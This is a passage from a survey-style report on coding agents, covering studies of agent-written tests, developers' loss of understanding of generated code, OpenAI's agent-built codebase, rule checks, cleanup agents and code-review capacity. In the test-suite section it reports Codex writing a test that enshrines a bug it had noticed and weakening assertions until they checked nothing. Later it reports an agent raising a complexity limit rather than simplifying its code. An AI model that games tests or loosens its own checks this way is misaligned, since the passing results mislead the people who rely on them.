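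A second study found little difference between agents' and humans' tests, but it is much weaker evidence. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) analysed Python test files from the AIDev dataset, 179,732 by agents and 24,941 by humans. They counted an assertion as strong if it checks something specific, such as an exact value, and as weak if it checks something less specific, such as whether a value exists. In a random sample of the agents' files, 85.4% of assertions were strong, compared with 88.1% in the human files.

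But the researchers' tool couldn't recognise the plain `assert` lines that many Python programmers use, including those in this report's examples. It found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the sampled agent files, and the researchers acknowledge that the two groups therefore can't be compared directly. A strong assertion can also be wrong, like the one that checked whether `apply_discount` returned 190 when the correct result was 180.

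Jhanglani and colleagues also found that agents tested special inputs more often than humans did. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of the sampled agent files and 11.2% of the human ones. But agents' tests more often contained code, such as random number generation, that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 commits from the same dataset. It found that agents' tests were longer than human ones, had more assertions for their length and raised coverage by about the same amount.

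### Whole suites written from existing code

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores for agents. The researchers removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in C++, Python and Rust and had three agents write new ones. The agents could read and run the code but had no internet access. The researchers also changed the names in each project to make the models less likely to recall the original tests.

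| Tests written by | Mutation score, all projects | Under 1,000 lines | 5,000 to 10,000 lines | Tests that check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 81.8% | 86.3% | 75.2% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 77.6% | 85.2% | 64.7% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 83.7% | 54.6% | 8.1% |
| Original developers | 62.5% | 67.4% | 56.6% | 10.7% |

The researchers looked for tests that check nothing by replacing the body of every function with code that does no real work and counting the tests that still passed. On average, the share that passed was similar for agents and humans. Some of these tests may still be useful, like the one for the shop's reprinted invoices. The share was higher in C++ and Rust than in Python for both agents and humans, possibly because an emptied function in C++ or Rust could return a default value such as 0, which is sometimes the right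 answer.

The agents' lead over the developers shrank as projects grew, and Codex had lost its lead by the time projects reached 5,000 lines. The shop's codebase is at least 40 times the size of the largest project in the study. The agents also had clearer instructions, which were to cover the public behaviour of every module, including errors and unusual cases. The developers of a small open-source project may have tested only what worried them. Pasternak and colleagues expect tests in large companies to be more thorough than those developers' tests.

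Agents did worse when they had to translate tests. For 50 of the C++ projects, the researchers supplied a Rust version of the program and asked the agents to translate the C++ tests into Rust. The translated suites scored 49% to 51% on average, compared with 56% for the originals. They detected fewer faults than the originals in 55% of the projects, and the losses in some projects were large. Tests that an agent wrote directly from the Rust code nearly always did at least as well as the translations. Sumner avoided this problem when porting Bun because its tests needed no translation.

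### Why the same models score so differently

Both this study and TestSuiteBench evaluated Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 scored 82% in this study and 55% on TestSuiteBench, while Sol scored 72% and 38%. Pasternak and colleagues used a high effort setting, but that can't explain the whole gap, because even at its highest setting Sol reached only 46.5% on TestSuiteBench.

The type of fault probably matters a lot. Pasternak and colleagues planted faults automatically, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, and a mistake like that is likely to make several tests fail. Most of the TestSuiteBench faults show up only in a test of one particular requirement. Reading the code may also help, because an agent can see each branch and write a test for it. An agent working from a specification has to work out which combinations of inputs might go wrong. Running the finished program didn't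 help Sol, but running a program doesn't reveal the branches inside it. No study has varied the type of fault and access to the code separately.

Agents that work from the code may also write tests that repeat its mistakes, which mutation scores don't reveal. In one of Pasternak and colleagues' projects, a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². While reasoning, Codex recognised the error, but it still wrote a test that required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, which should be 4π. Its instructions were partly to blame because they prohibited changes to the program and required every test to pass, but Codex could have left the area untested. A test based on a specification with the correct formula would have exposed the bug. The researchers found similar problems in 11% of 675 Codex runs, including assertions that Codex had weakened until they no longer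 checked what it had intended.

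## Do developers still understand code that agents wrote?

Anyone who remembers the formula for the area of a circle can see that Codex's test was wrong. But the rule for the shop's delivery fee isn't in any textbook, so to judge a test of it, somebody has to know what the owner wants and how the code is supposed to achieve it.

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this knowledge is the main product of programming and that the code is secondary. He called the knowledge the programmers' theory of the program. People who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the work it supports, give reasons for each part and see where a new request fits into the design. In the shop, they would know that the delivery and return fees match only by coincidence and that reprinting an invoice recalculates the fee.

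One of Naur's examples was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the code and full documentation, and could ask the first group for advice. Even so, several of its proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that a new team can't revive it from the code and documents alone.

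Naur probably went too far, since programmers often inherit code from strangers and eventually learn to change it safely. But his example shows that good documentation isn't always enough. He also assumed that whoever wrote a program had a theory of it, at least for a while. When an agent writes the code, its session ends afterward, and the programmer who requested the change may have read very little of it.

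### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to AI-assisted programming. Storey taught a course in which student teams used generative AI to build software products quickly. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into the problem with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

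Storey therefore distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code, like the shop's three fee functions. Cognitive debt is the team's loss of shared understanding of the system, as when nobody remembers that the mobile app calculates its own fee. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, limits and reasons. If nobody recorded why foreign orders cost €15 to deliver, a programmer can't tell whether the figure covers a real cost or is an old guess.

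A team can have one kind of debt without the others. An agent might merge the three fee functions overnight, which would remove technical debt but leave the team with code it understands less well than the old version. The debts can also make each other worse, because people who don't understand a system tend to change it badly, and badly written code is harder to understand. Storey considers intent debt especially hard to fix late. A team can tidy old code at any time, but it may be unable to recover the reason for a decision once everyone has forgotten it.

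Other authors use these terms differently. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 texts, mostly blog posts and articles by software practitioners. Some of these texts use "comprehension debt" for one developer's lack of understanding and "cognitive debt" for a whole team's, while others don't separate the two. The paper itself defines cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand. By that definition, a team that will throw a prototype away next week has almost no cognitive debt, however little it understands the code.

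### An experiment with planted faults

These arguments and definitions don't show how much understanding people lose. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured this for small programs in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three tasks each required one function: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

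The researchers told participants that the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, to discourage them from studying their code more closely than usual. Each participant's two programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four faults in each program, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. They also planted five in a finished program for the third task, and the participant had never seen that program. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it or using AI.

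| How the participant knew the code | Faults found | Average length of search | Adjusted time per fault found | Finds credited to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s | 59.3% |
| Wrote it with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s | 34.3% |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s | – |

Adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, the time people needed per fault was 22% lower in code they had written by hand than in code they had written with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1% to 38%.

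The gap between assisted and unseen code is much bigger, which suggests that people learn a good deal from writing prompts and fitting the answers together. But they had also spent about 15 minutes working on the problem, which they hadn't done for the unseen program, so some of what they learned was probably about the problem and not the code.

The assistant reduced the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. The extra half-minute of searching is small compared with the ten minutes saved, but participants also missed more faults. In a real program, a single missed fault could take up much more time than the assistant saved.

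People who copied more of the assistant's code, and who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault. Copying may not have caused the delay, because participants chose how to use the assistant and less engaged ones may have copied more. Ten participants said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

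The search for faults is partly a memory test, as the last column of the table shows. Participants searched during the same session, while their handwritten code was still fresh in their minds, and that advantage would probably shrink over several months. But the experiment may also understate the loss of understanding. Each program was a single function, which a careful reader can work out from scratch. The assistant was Qwen3-32B, a small model by today's standards, with its reasoning mode turned off. In the researchers' own trials, its first attempt at the grading task was wrong all ten times, so participants often had to get involved. A current agent would probably have solved all three tasks immediately, giving participants less reason to look at the code.

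### Learning a library, and other experiments

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic experiment, tested how well developers learned an unfamiliar library with and without AI assistance. It asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant group also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

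Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug most of their code averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it about concepts or had it explain its code averaged 65% or more. These groups were small and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so their way of using it may not have caused the whole difference. The quiz also tested knowledge of Trio rather than of a particular codebase, and a developer who already knows the library has less to learn from writing the code by hand. The main result is more believable because it comes from a company that sells coding agents.

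Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller experiments from 2026. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, 15 people extended an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot improved their performance on the tasks but not their understanding of the codebase. Those who frequently checked the results tended to understand more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding when 21 people worked with and without AI. But participants who let the AI lead did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to explain the code or apply what they had learned.

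*(Im)Paired Programming* is the only one of these experiments that tested people who had used a coding agent to write their own program. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, the agent users among its 54 students scored substantially lower than the chatbot users when asked to recall their code and say what parts of it were for. None of the students worked without AI, so the experiment shows only that agents left them with less understanding than chatbots did.

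### What developers say and what they can do

Researchers studying developers' everyday work usually ask them how well they understand their code instead of testing them. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% includes people who were fairly confident. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

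Another survey found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools and so has a commercial interest in this finding. Neither survey tested whether respondents understood any code.

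Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, did both with developers in Bangladesh. Of the 116 people they surveyed, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not afterwards explain. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single occasion is enough for someone to agree. Many programmers could say the same about an answer they once copied from a website.

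The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. About halfway through each session, they asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others couldn't find the code, although they had been working on the application less than an hour earlier.

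Two more developers had typed almost no code themselves but were as quick as those who had written their own. Their teams had given the agent standing instructions that made it organise code in a way the developers already knew. A developer can therefore navigate code they haven't read if it follows familiar conventions, but they may not know whether each rule in it is right.

Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on having written the code or knowing its conventions, not on seniority. But all three participants who couldn't find the code were among the study's five junior developers, so seniority may have mattered too. These factors are hard to separate with so few participants.

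People seem to have some idea of how well they understand their code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, those who rated their understanding higher also tended to find faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their handwritten and assisted programs equally, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when that output is wrong. Asking a team's members to explain or change code is therefore a better test of their understanding than how confident they are.

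### Putting off understanding

Some developers know that they don't understand their code. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software work, 15 of them at large technology companies. Most also used agents to write their own code, and one had submitted around 100,000 lines in six months without typing any of them.

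Several developers described accepting code because it ran and leaving understanding it until later. One said that this makes the code impossible to reorganise, because "you have no way to begin". Another compared AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt they had no choice but to keep moving. Lyu and colleagues use "comprehension debt" specifically for understanding that a team has knowingly postponed.

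When such code fails, some teams hand the repair back to an agent. One developer described asking the agent to analyse and fix a bug, then running the regression tests. This can work well if the tests cover whatever the repair might break. But people learn nothing about the code this way, so they are no better prepared for the next failure.

The researchers asked 80 other builders of agents to rate 12 practices, and this one came last. Only 53.9% called it effective, although people who build agents might be expected to favour it. The rating is an opinion, since the study didn't compare repairs by agents with repairs by people who understood the code. Agents also need somebody to notice the fault. In the three-change benchmark SWE-Maintain, they almost never repaired an earlier failure that nobody had mentioned.

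The texts that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed contain similar accounts. One describes a ten-minute fix that turns into a four-hour investigation because nobody understands the system. Another warns that engineers start to avoid parts of a program they no longer trust. Unlike the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed, many of these writers say that the code worked and the tests passed, so nobody noticed the problem until somebody had to change something.

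The review doesn't measure how common these problems are, and the writers of the texts it covers influence each other. More of the texts date from March 2026 than from any other month. Storey, one of the reviewers, had popularised the term "cognitive debt" in a blog post the month before.

### How much does a team need to understand?

Storey accepts that nobody ever understood the whole of a large system, and says a team needs only enough shared understanding to make changes safely and coordinate its work. The shop's checkout programmer doesn't have to understand warehouse labels if a colleague does. But if an agent wrote the label code and nobody read it, there is no colleague to ask.

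Even before agents, teams lost understanding of old code whenever the developers who wrote it left. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes making a small change to a codebase that thousands of people have contributed to since the George W. Bush presidency. Nobody had touched the relevant parts for nearly ten years. Storey argues that AI makes such gaps in understanding grow faster and makes them harder to notice. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured how much of a codebase at least one team member could explain before and after the team adopted agents.

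Another reply is that programmers already depend on compilers and libraries whose code they have never read. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees recalled that people once distrusted compilers and checked the machine code, but mostly stopped. The interviewee predicted that "AI will be the same thing." The comparison works for code that is precisely described, well tested and has little reason to change. If an agent writes a function that converts dates to Dutch time, the shop can treat it much like a library.

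The comparison with compilers and libraries works less well for the delivery fee. A C program determines what the compiled program must do, so programmers can reason about the C and ignore the machine code. The owner's one-sentence request didn't specify what should happen to old invoices, and only the agent's code determines that. When the rule changes, the team also keeps that code and edits it, whereas programmers don't edit a compiler's output by hand. A popular library also has maintainers and thousands of other users who find its faults, but the shop has to find the faults in its fee function itself.

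The strongest reply is that an agent can explain any piece of code on request. A programmer who has never seen `delivery_fee` can ask which programs call it and get an answer in seconds, while finding out by reading might take an hour. Oertel and colleagues' participants and the developers who took Anthropic's quiz had to work without such help, so their scores measure only what they knew unaided. A programmer with an agent might do the same maintenance job perfectly well. Developers who asked for explanations also had high quiz scores, which suggests that people can learn from an assistant if they want to.

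But an agent can explain only what it can find. The developer with the ten-year-old code had expected AI to remove the need to learn the system. The AI could find the code, but the solution depended on information that wasn't visible there. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had the same trouble with reasons that developers never write down. Unlike a person, the model can't ask whoever wrote the code. If nobody recorded why foreign orders cost €15, an agent can report the figure but has no reliable way to discover the reason. One author in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warns that AI may then invent a convincing one.

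Storey also warns that a team may store generated explanations as documentation and feel that it understands a system nobody has thought about. To expose gaps in understanding, Storey suggests that developers regularly walk their colleagues through code they did not write. Some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed tell their agents to stop and ask a person, instead of guessing, when the reasons for a decision are missing. In the survey, 83.5% of builders called this effective. It works only if somebody still knows the answer, so Storey advises teams to write down their reasons and the options they rejected when they make a decision.

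## Can automated rules and cleanup agents keep a codebase in order?

Written advice helps only if agents follow it. In SlopCodeBench, prompts asking for better code mostly improved the first version but didn't slow the decline in quality that followed. Some teams therefore turn their advice into programs that reject any change breaking a rule, and run other agents on a schedule to clean up whatever gets through. An OpenAI team has given the fullest account of this approach.

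### OpenAI's million-line product

In late August 2025, the team started with an empty repository and a ban on human-written code. Lopopolo reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, all written by Codex agents in about 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. The product, a desktop application, had hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and Lopopolo estimates that building it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

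In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. Whenever an agent failed, the engineers looked for a missing tool, document or building block and had Codex add it.

People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Other agents reviewed each change, and the agent that wrote it kept revising until they approved it. At first these revisions sometimes never ended, because the writing agent accepted every comment. The team then told the reviewing agents to favour merging and let the writing agent postpone or reject their comments. By the time of the interview, people did most of their reviewing after merging, though a person still had to approve a trial run of the application before each release.

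The agents' instructions start with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of documents. The folder holds designs, plans, records of known technical debt and a quality grade for each part of the product. The team first tried one enormous instruction file, but it left too little room for the task and the code, and it soon went out of date. Automatic checks now verify that the documents link to each other correctly, and a scheduled agent looks for any that no longer match the code.

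Within each business area, the code is divided into six fixed layers, from data types and settings to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may go in only one direction. In the online shop, such a rule could stop the fee calculation from depending on the code that draws the checkout page. Programs that Codex wrote enforce the dependency rule at every change. Other rules limit file length and standardise names.

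When an agent breaks a rule, the error message explains how to fix the problem. The agent gets the instruction when it needs it and doesn't have to keep track of every rule throughout a long conversation. New rules often come from mistakes. For example, after a network request with no time limit triggered an alert, Lopopolo had Codex add the limit and change the team's documents to require one for every network request.

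Rules didn't catch everything, and agents copied existing poor code. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but this became impractical as output grew. Lopopolo explained in an April 2026 talk that they began using the day to turn recurring complaints into documents, checks and specialised reviewing agents. They also wrote down general principles, such as using shared helpers instead of writing new ones. Scheduled agents now search for code that breaks these principles and open small pull requests to fix it. A person can review most of these in less than a minute.

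Lopopolo admits that the team doesn't yet know how well the design of a system written entirely by agents will hold together over years.

### What the team has said since

Later accounts describe much higher output, but sources conflict on the starting rate. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week, whereas Lopopolo's own article gives 3.5 per day. The daily figure is probably right, because at 3.5 a week even seven engineers would have merged only about 540 in five months. If so, output rose about fourfold rather than twentyfold.

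The number of packages, which are separate units of code with defined boundaries, has grown too. Lopopolo put it at about 500 in the Latent Space interview and 750 in the talk. He accepts that this would be excessive for an ordinary team of seven, but argues that each engineer now directs as much work as 10 to 50 people would do. That may justify the boundaries, or the rules may have produced needless layers. The team hasn't published anything that would settle the question.

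The rules also haven't kept the engineers familiar with the code. Lopopolo says he has "lost track very often" of its state. A colleague once replaced the tool that let agents operate the application, and Lopopolo didn't notice because his own agent used the new one. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell each other what has changed.

People also still do the hardest reorganisations of the code. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, describe a system that lets agents take jobs from a task list and add their own suggestions for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). On some OpenAI teams, merged pull requests rose sixfold in three weeks. But agents sometimes produced something plainly wrong, and engineers kept the ambiguous problems for themselves. In November, OpenAI's Brian Yang listed "slop" among the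 problems of another product with no human-written code, the advertising system in ChatGPT, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026).

This shows that a small team can build a large, working application with agents and keep extending it for months. We can't tell how much the rules contributed, because nobody built the same product without them. The code is private, so outsiders can't rate it the way Software Improvement Group rated FastRender. OpenAI hasn't reported how many duplicates the code contains or whether changes are getting slower.

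Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that OpenAI sells Codex and benefits if people believe that agents can maintain code. She also finds nothing in Lopopolo's article about verifying that the product behaves correctly. That is a little harsh, since he describes agents that operate the application and record videos of a bug before and after fixing it. But he gives no figures for how often faults reach users.

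Böckeler doubts that the approach is worth the effort in many older codebases. She compares it to running an automatic checker on old code for the first time and being overwhelmed by warnings. Lopopolo also stresses that his team started from nothing and that others shouldn't assume the method works everywhere.

### A rule that misses a duplicate

Suppose the online shop keeps its price calculations in a folder called `pricing` and its web pages in one called `website`. A rule prohibits anything in `pricing` from importing, or using, code from `website`. An agent working on `delivery_fee` wants to know the customer's country and adds this line:

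```python
from website.checkout_page import selected_country
```

The check rejects the change with this message:

```text
pricing/delivery.py must not import from website/.
Prices must also work for telephone orders, which have no web page.
Use order.country instead.
```

The agent follows the message and the fault is gone within seconds. Later, another agent has to show the delivery cost on written quotes. It doesn't find `delivery_fee`, so it writes a new function:

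```python
# pricing/quotes.py
def postage(order):
    goods = order.total - order.discount
    return 0 if goods >= 50 else 5
```

This function is in the right folder, imports nothing and has a complexity of two, so it breaks none of the rules. But it does the same job as `delivery_fee` and gets some charges wrong. It calculates €5 instead of €15 for a Belgian customer, charges members who should get free delivery and ignores three-for-two offers.

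The team can add a rule that rejects `order.total - order.discount` and directs the agent to call `discounted_total`. Lopopolo's team has similar rules that make agents use the standard version of common helpers. But somebody has to notice the first duplicate before the team can write the rule, and the rule will still miss code that adds up the prices in a slightly different way.

A cleanup agent has a better chance, because it can read both functions and compare what they do. It can also make the code worse, for example by merging the delivery and return fees, which match only by coincidence. A reviewer who spends less than a minute on the pull request could easily miss the mistake.

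### Which checks catch what

Böckeler ran many of these checks on a project of her own. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, she distinguishes guides, which steer an agent before it acts, from sensors, which give it feedback afterwards. For *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, she had agents rebuild an internal dashboard from scratch. She gave them almost no written guidance on code quality, to see what the sensors achieved on their own.

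A type checker, a security scanner and a search for accidentally published passwords also ran, but she says little about their results. This table summarises what she reports about the others:

| Sensor | What it caught | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on length and complexity | Long files and functions | The agent often raised the complexity limit instead of simplifying the code |
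| Dependency rules | A handful of forbidden imports, which the agent then fixed | Anything that doesn't show in imports, file names or folders |
| Counts of connections between files, interpreted by AI | One file that exposed a whole folder to the rest of the program | It reported two deliberate design choices as serious faults |
| AI review of the design | Duplicated code and misplaced login code | One problem that only a second run found |
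| Test coverage | Code that no test runs | Unchecked results in a file with 100% coverage |
| Mutation testing | 13 undetected faults in that file | Whether the tests expect the right behaviour |

The wording of the messages seemed to matter. Böckeler let the agent raise a limit slightly if it judged a rewrite unnecessary. Complexity was the only limit it raised often, and she later found that it was also the only one without a message describing an increase as a rare exception. When she pushed the agent to try again, it suggested good ways to simplify the code.

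Rules also had side effects. The limits on length led the agent to split up large functions, which was often useful. But on the web pages, the limits also contributed to chains of ever smaller components, each passing a long list of values to the next. These chains resemble the needless layers that Merz complained about.

None of the checks that ran while the agents worked had caught the duplicates. Böckeler found them only when she had an AI model review the design of the nearly finished program, following detailed instructions written by the software designer Vlad Khononov. All three files that handled requests to the server contained almost the same code. Two of the three pages fetched their data in the same way, but the agent had written a different method for the third. The review also explained why a change to how users pick dates had affected more than 40 files. The program passed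 the same values separately through every level, although an agent had already created an object to hold them together.

This is one developer's experience with one small program, and Böckeler didn't build a version without sensors for comparison, so it can't show how much the sensors improved the code. It is more useful as evidence of which checks can detect which faults, and she reports the disappointing results along with the good ones.

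### RACER at Meta

*Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, a cleanup system that Meta has measured across the whole company. RACER searches Meta's shared codebase for unused code, outdated functions, warnings and overly complex functions. It creates a task for each problem and gives the task to a coding agent, along with one of more than 500 prepared sets of instructions. The agent edits and compiles the code until it fixes the problem or has to give up. Automatic checks and a reviewing agent assess the result, and RACER then sends it to an engineer, who can accept, edit or reject it.

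The researchers used Meta's own estimate of how long an engineer spends at the computer on each change:

| Merged change | Average time, compared with an ordinary change by hand |
|---|---|
| Cleanup by hand | 76% |
| RACER change that an engineer edited | 34% |
| RACER change that nobody edited | 4% |

Engineers left 35% of RACER's merged changes unedited. Those were probably the easiest, so the 4% doesn't mean RACER would save nearly all the work on any given cleanup. The data also cover only merged changes, which leaves out the time engineers spent on rejected proposals.

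Mockus and colleagues estimate that over four months RACER saved as much work as several hundred engineers would do, after subtracting the time it took to build and maintain it. Because Meta is so large, this is only about 0.5% to 0.7% of the time its engineers spent writing changes, by the paper's figures. The estimate leaves out the cost of computing.

The researchers also tested whether RACER's cleanup made later work easier. They compared how long changes took before and after cleanup in files that either people or RACER had cleaned up during a three-month period. After adjusting for the size of the change, the engineer's experience and other factors, they found that the time fell by about 18% for files cleaned up by people and about 22% for those cleaned up by RACER. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

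So RACER's work seems to be at least as useful as human cleanup, and this is the best evidence so far that cleanup agents do more than rearrange code. But the study didn't compare the cleaned files with files that nobody cleaned up. If better AI tools were speeding up work throughout Meta, the times would have fallen anyway, so the 18% and 22% don't show how much either kind of cleanup helped. RACER may also have picked files that were easier to improve. The follow-up lasted two months and measured time but not faults.

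RACER works on problems that existing tools can already find. The targets listed in the paper don't include functions that repeat each other's behaviour, so RACER could leave `postage` in the shop's code as long as it was short and something called it. An engineer also has to approve every change, which limits how much cleanup RACER can do.

### What a controlled test would compare

*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examined 246 repositories and 57 publications and found almost no proper measurements of whether harnesses work. The main exception tested one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, and the model's success rate ranged from 68% to 88%. The best and worst harnesses differed by five tasks, so chance could account for much of the gap. The test also measured only whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they left maintainable code.

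The best controlled evidence on automatic feedback is still the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, in which agents received lists of their complex functions. No one seems to have run a comparable test of dependency rules or cleanup agents, including the one that merged duplicate code in Carlini's C compiler.

A controlled test could give the same model the same codebase and the same series of requests under several conditions. The first group of agents would have only the project's tests, the second would also have written guidance, the third would have rules as well, and the fourth would have all of these plus cleanup agents. Another group could receive error messages that name the fault without explaining how to fix it, to test whether repair instructions matter. Agents vary from run to run, so each group would need many runs. Every group should also have the same budget, since groups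 without cleanup agents could spend that money on more testing.

The researchers should give the finished codebases to programmers and new agents who have never seen them, ask for further changes, and record the time taken and the regressions. This would be a better measure than whether the code follows the rules, because agents given a 50-line limit on functions will write shorter functions whether or not the code gets easier to change. The researchers could also run functions on the same inputs to find duplicates like `postage` and `delivery_fee`, then have people judge which ones ought to change together. They should weigh any benefits against the time people spend writing rules and approving cleanup.

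The test would be worth running on both a new project and an old one, because Böckeler's doubts concern old code. Agents could also work through several years of a project's past changes in a few weeks, which would address part of what Lopopolo's team doesn't know. It would be harder to reproduce what happens when the engineers who chose the rules leave and nobody remembers why a rule exists.

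## What must people still check, and can they keep up?

The OpenAI team's million lines came in about 1,500 pull requests, or roughly 670 lines each. Lopopolo reports 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer's agents produced about 2,300 lines a day. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour would need nearly six hours to read them, not counting the time needed to decide what to build next or deal with anything that broke.

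The reading speed comes from a study of Cisco's teleconferencing software, in which 50 developers reviewed every change for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* concludes that reviewers should read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, cover no more than 400 lines at once and stop after an hour. Beyond those limits, reviewers found fewer defects per line. The limits are only a rough guide, because long changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find. Cisco used Smart Bear's review tool, and Smart Bear also analysed the data. The average review covered 1,280 lines, so Cisco's developers often exceeded the limits, unless a few enormous changes raised the average.

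Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, recommend reviewing code even more slowly. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and the other of 246, and adjusted for differences in the developers' ability. Individual reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in the code. At that speed, a day's output from one engineer's agents would take nearly 12 hours to read, and many defects would still get through.

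The true reading time is probably longer, because the million lines are only what remained after five months, and reviewers would also have had to read lines that agents later replaced. If a third of the lines agents wrote were gone by the end, the six hours would become almost nine. But the total includes documentation, which people can read faster than code. By one later account, output reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week. If pull requests stayed the same size, reading one day's work would take 23 hours.

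Few teams produce this much, but the volume is growing elsewhere too. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

### Read everything, read the risky parts or read no code

Some companies still require a person to approve every change. Google says its engineers approve its AI-generated code, and at Meta an engineer has to accept each change from the cleanup system RACER. Approving a change doesn't necessarily mean reading all of it. In a survey of 116 developers by Latif and colleagues, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. The rest said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors.

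Reading the code also helps people understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, agent users who reviewed each file understood their program better than those who accepted edits automatically, but not as well as the chatbot users did.

The main objection to reading everything is that it limits agents' output to what people can read. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) therefore proposes matching the checks to the risk. A dangerous change might need security checks, tests written by people, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a harmless one could go through automatically. An engineer with an hour and a half a day for review can read about 600 lines at Cisco's rate, which is a quarter of the OpenAI team's output per engineer, and the difficulty is choosing the right quarter. In the online shop, the one-line edit to the free-delivery threshold changed old invoices.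 A rule based on what the code affects, such as prices and payments, would have stopped that edit, but one based on the size of the change would have let it through.

Many reviewers already screen changes informally. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of the reviewers surveyed said they ask for things like a human's reasons for the change, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner before they start a review. One reviewer refuses to review a mostly AI-generated change if "no human can explain or maintain it".

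*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reviewing agents' code approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. It proposes that independent agents review the code instead, with people involved only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk.

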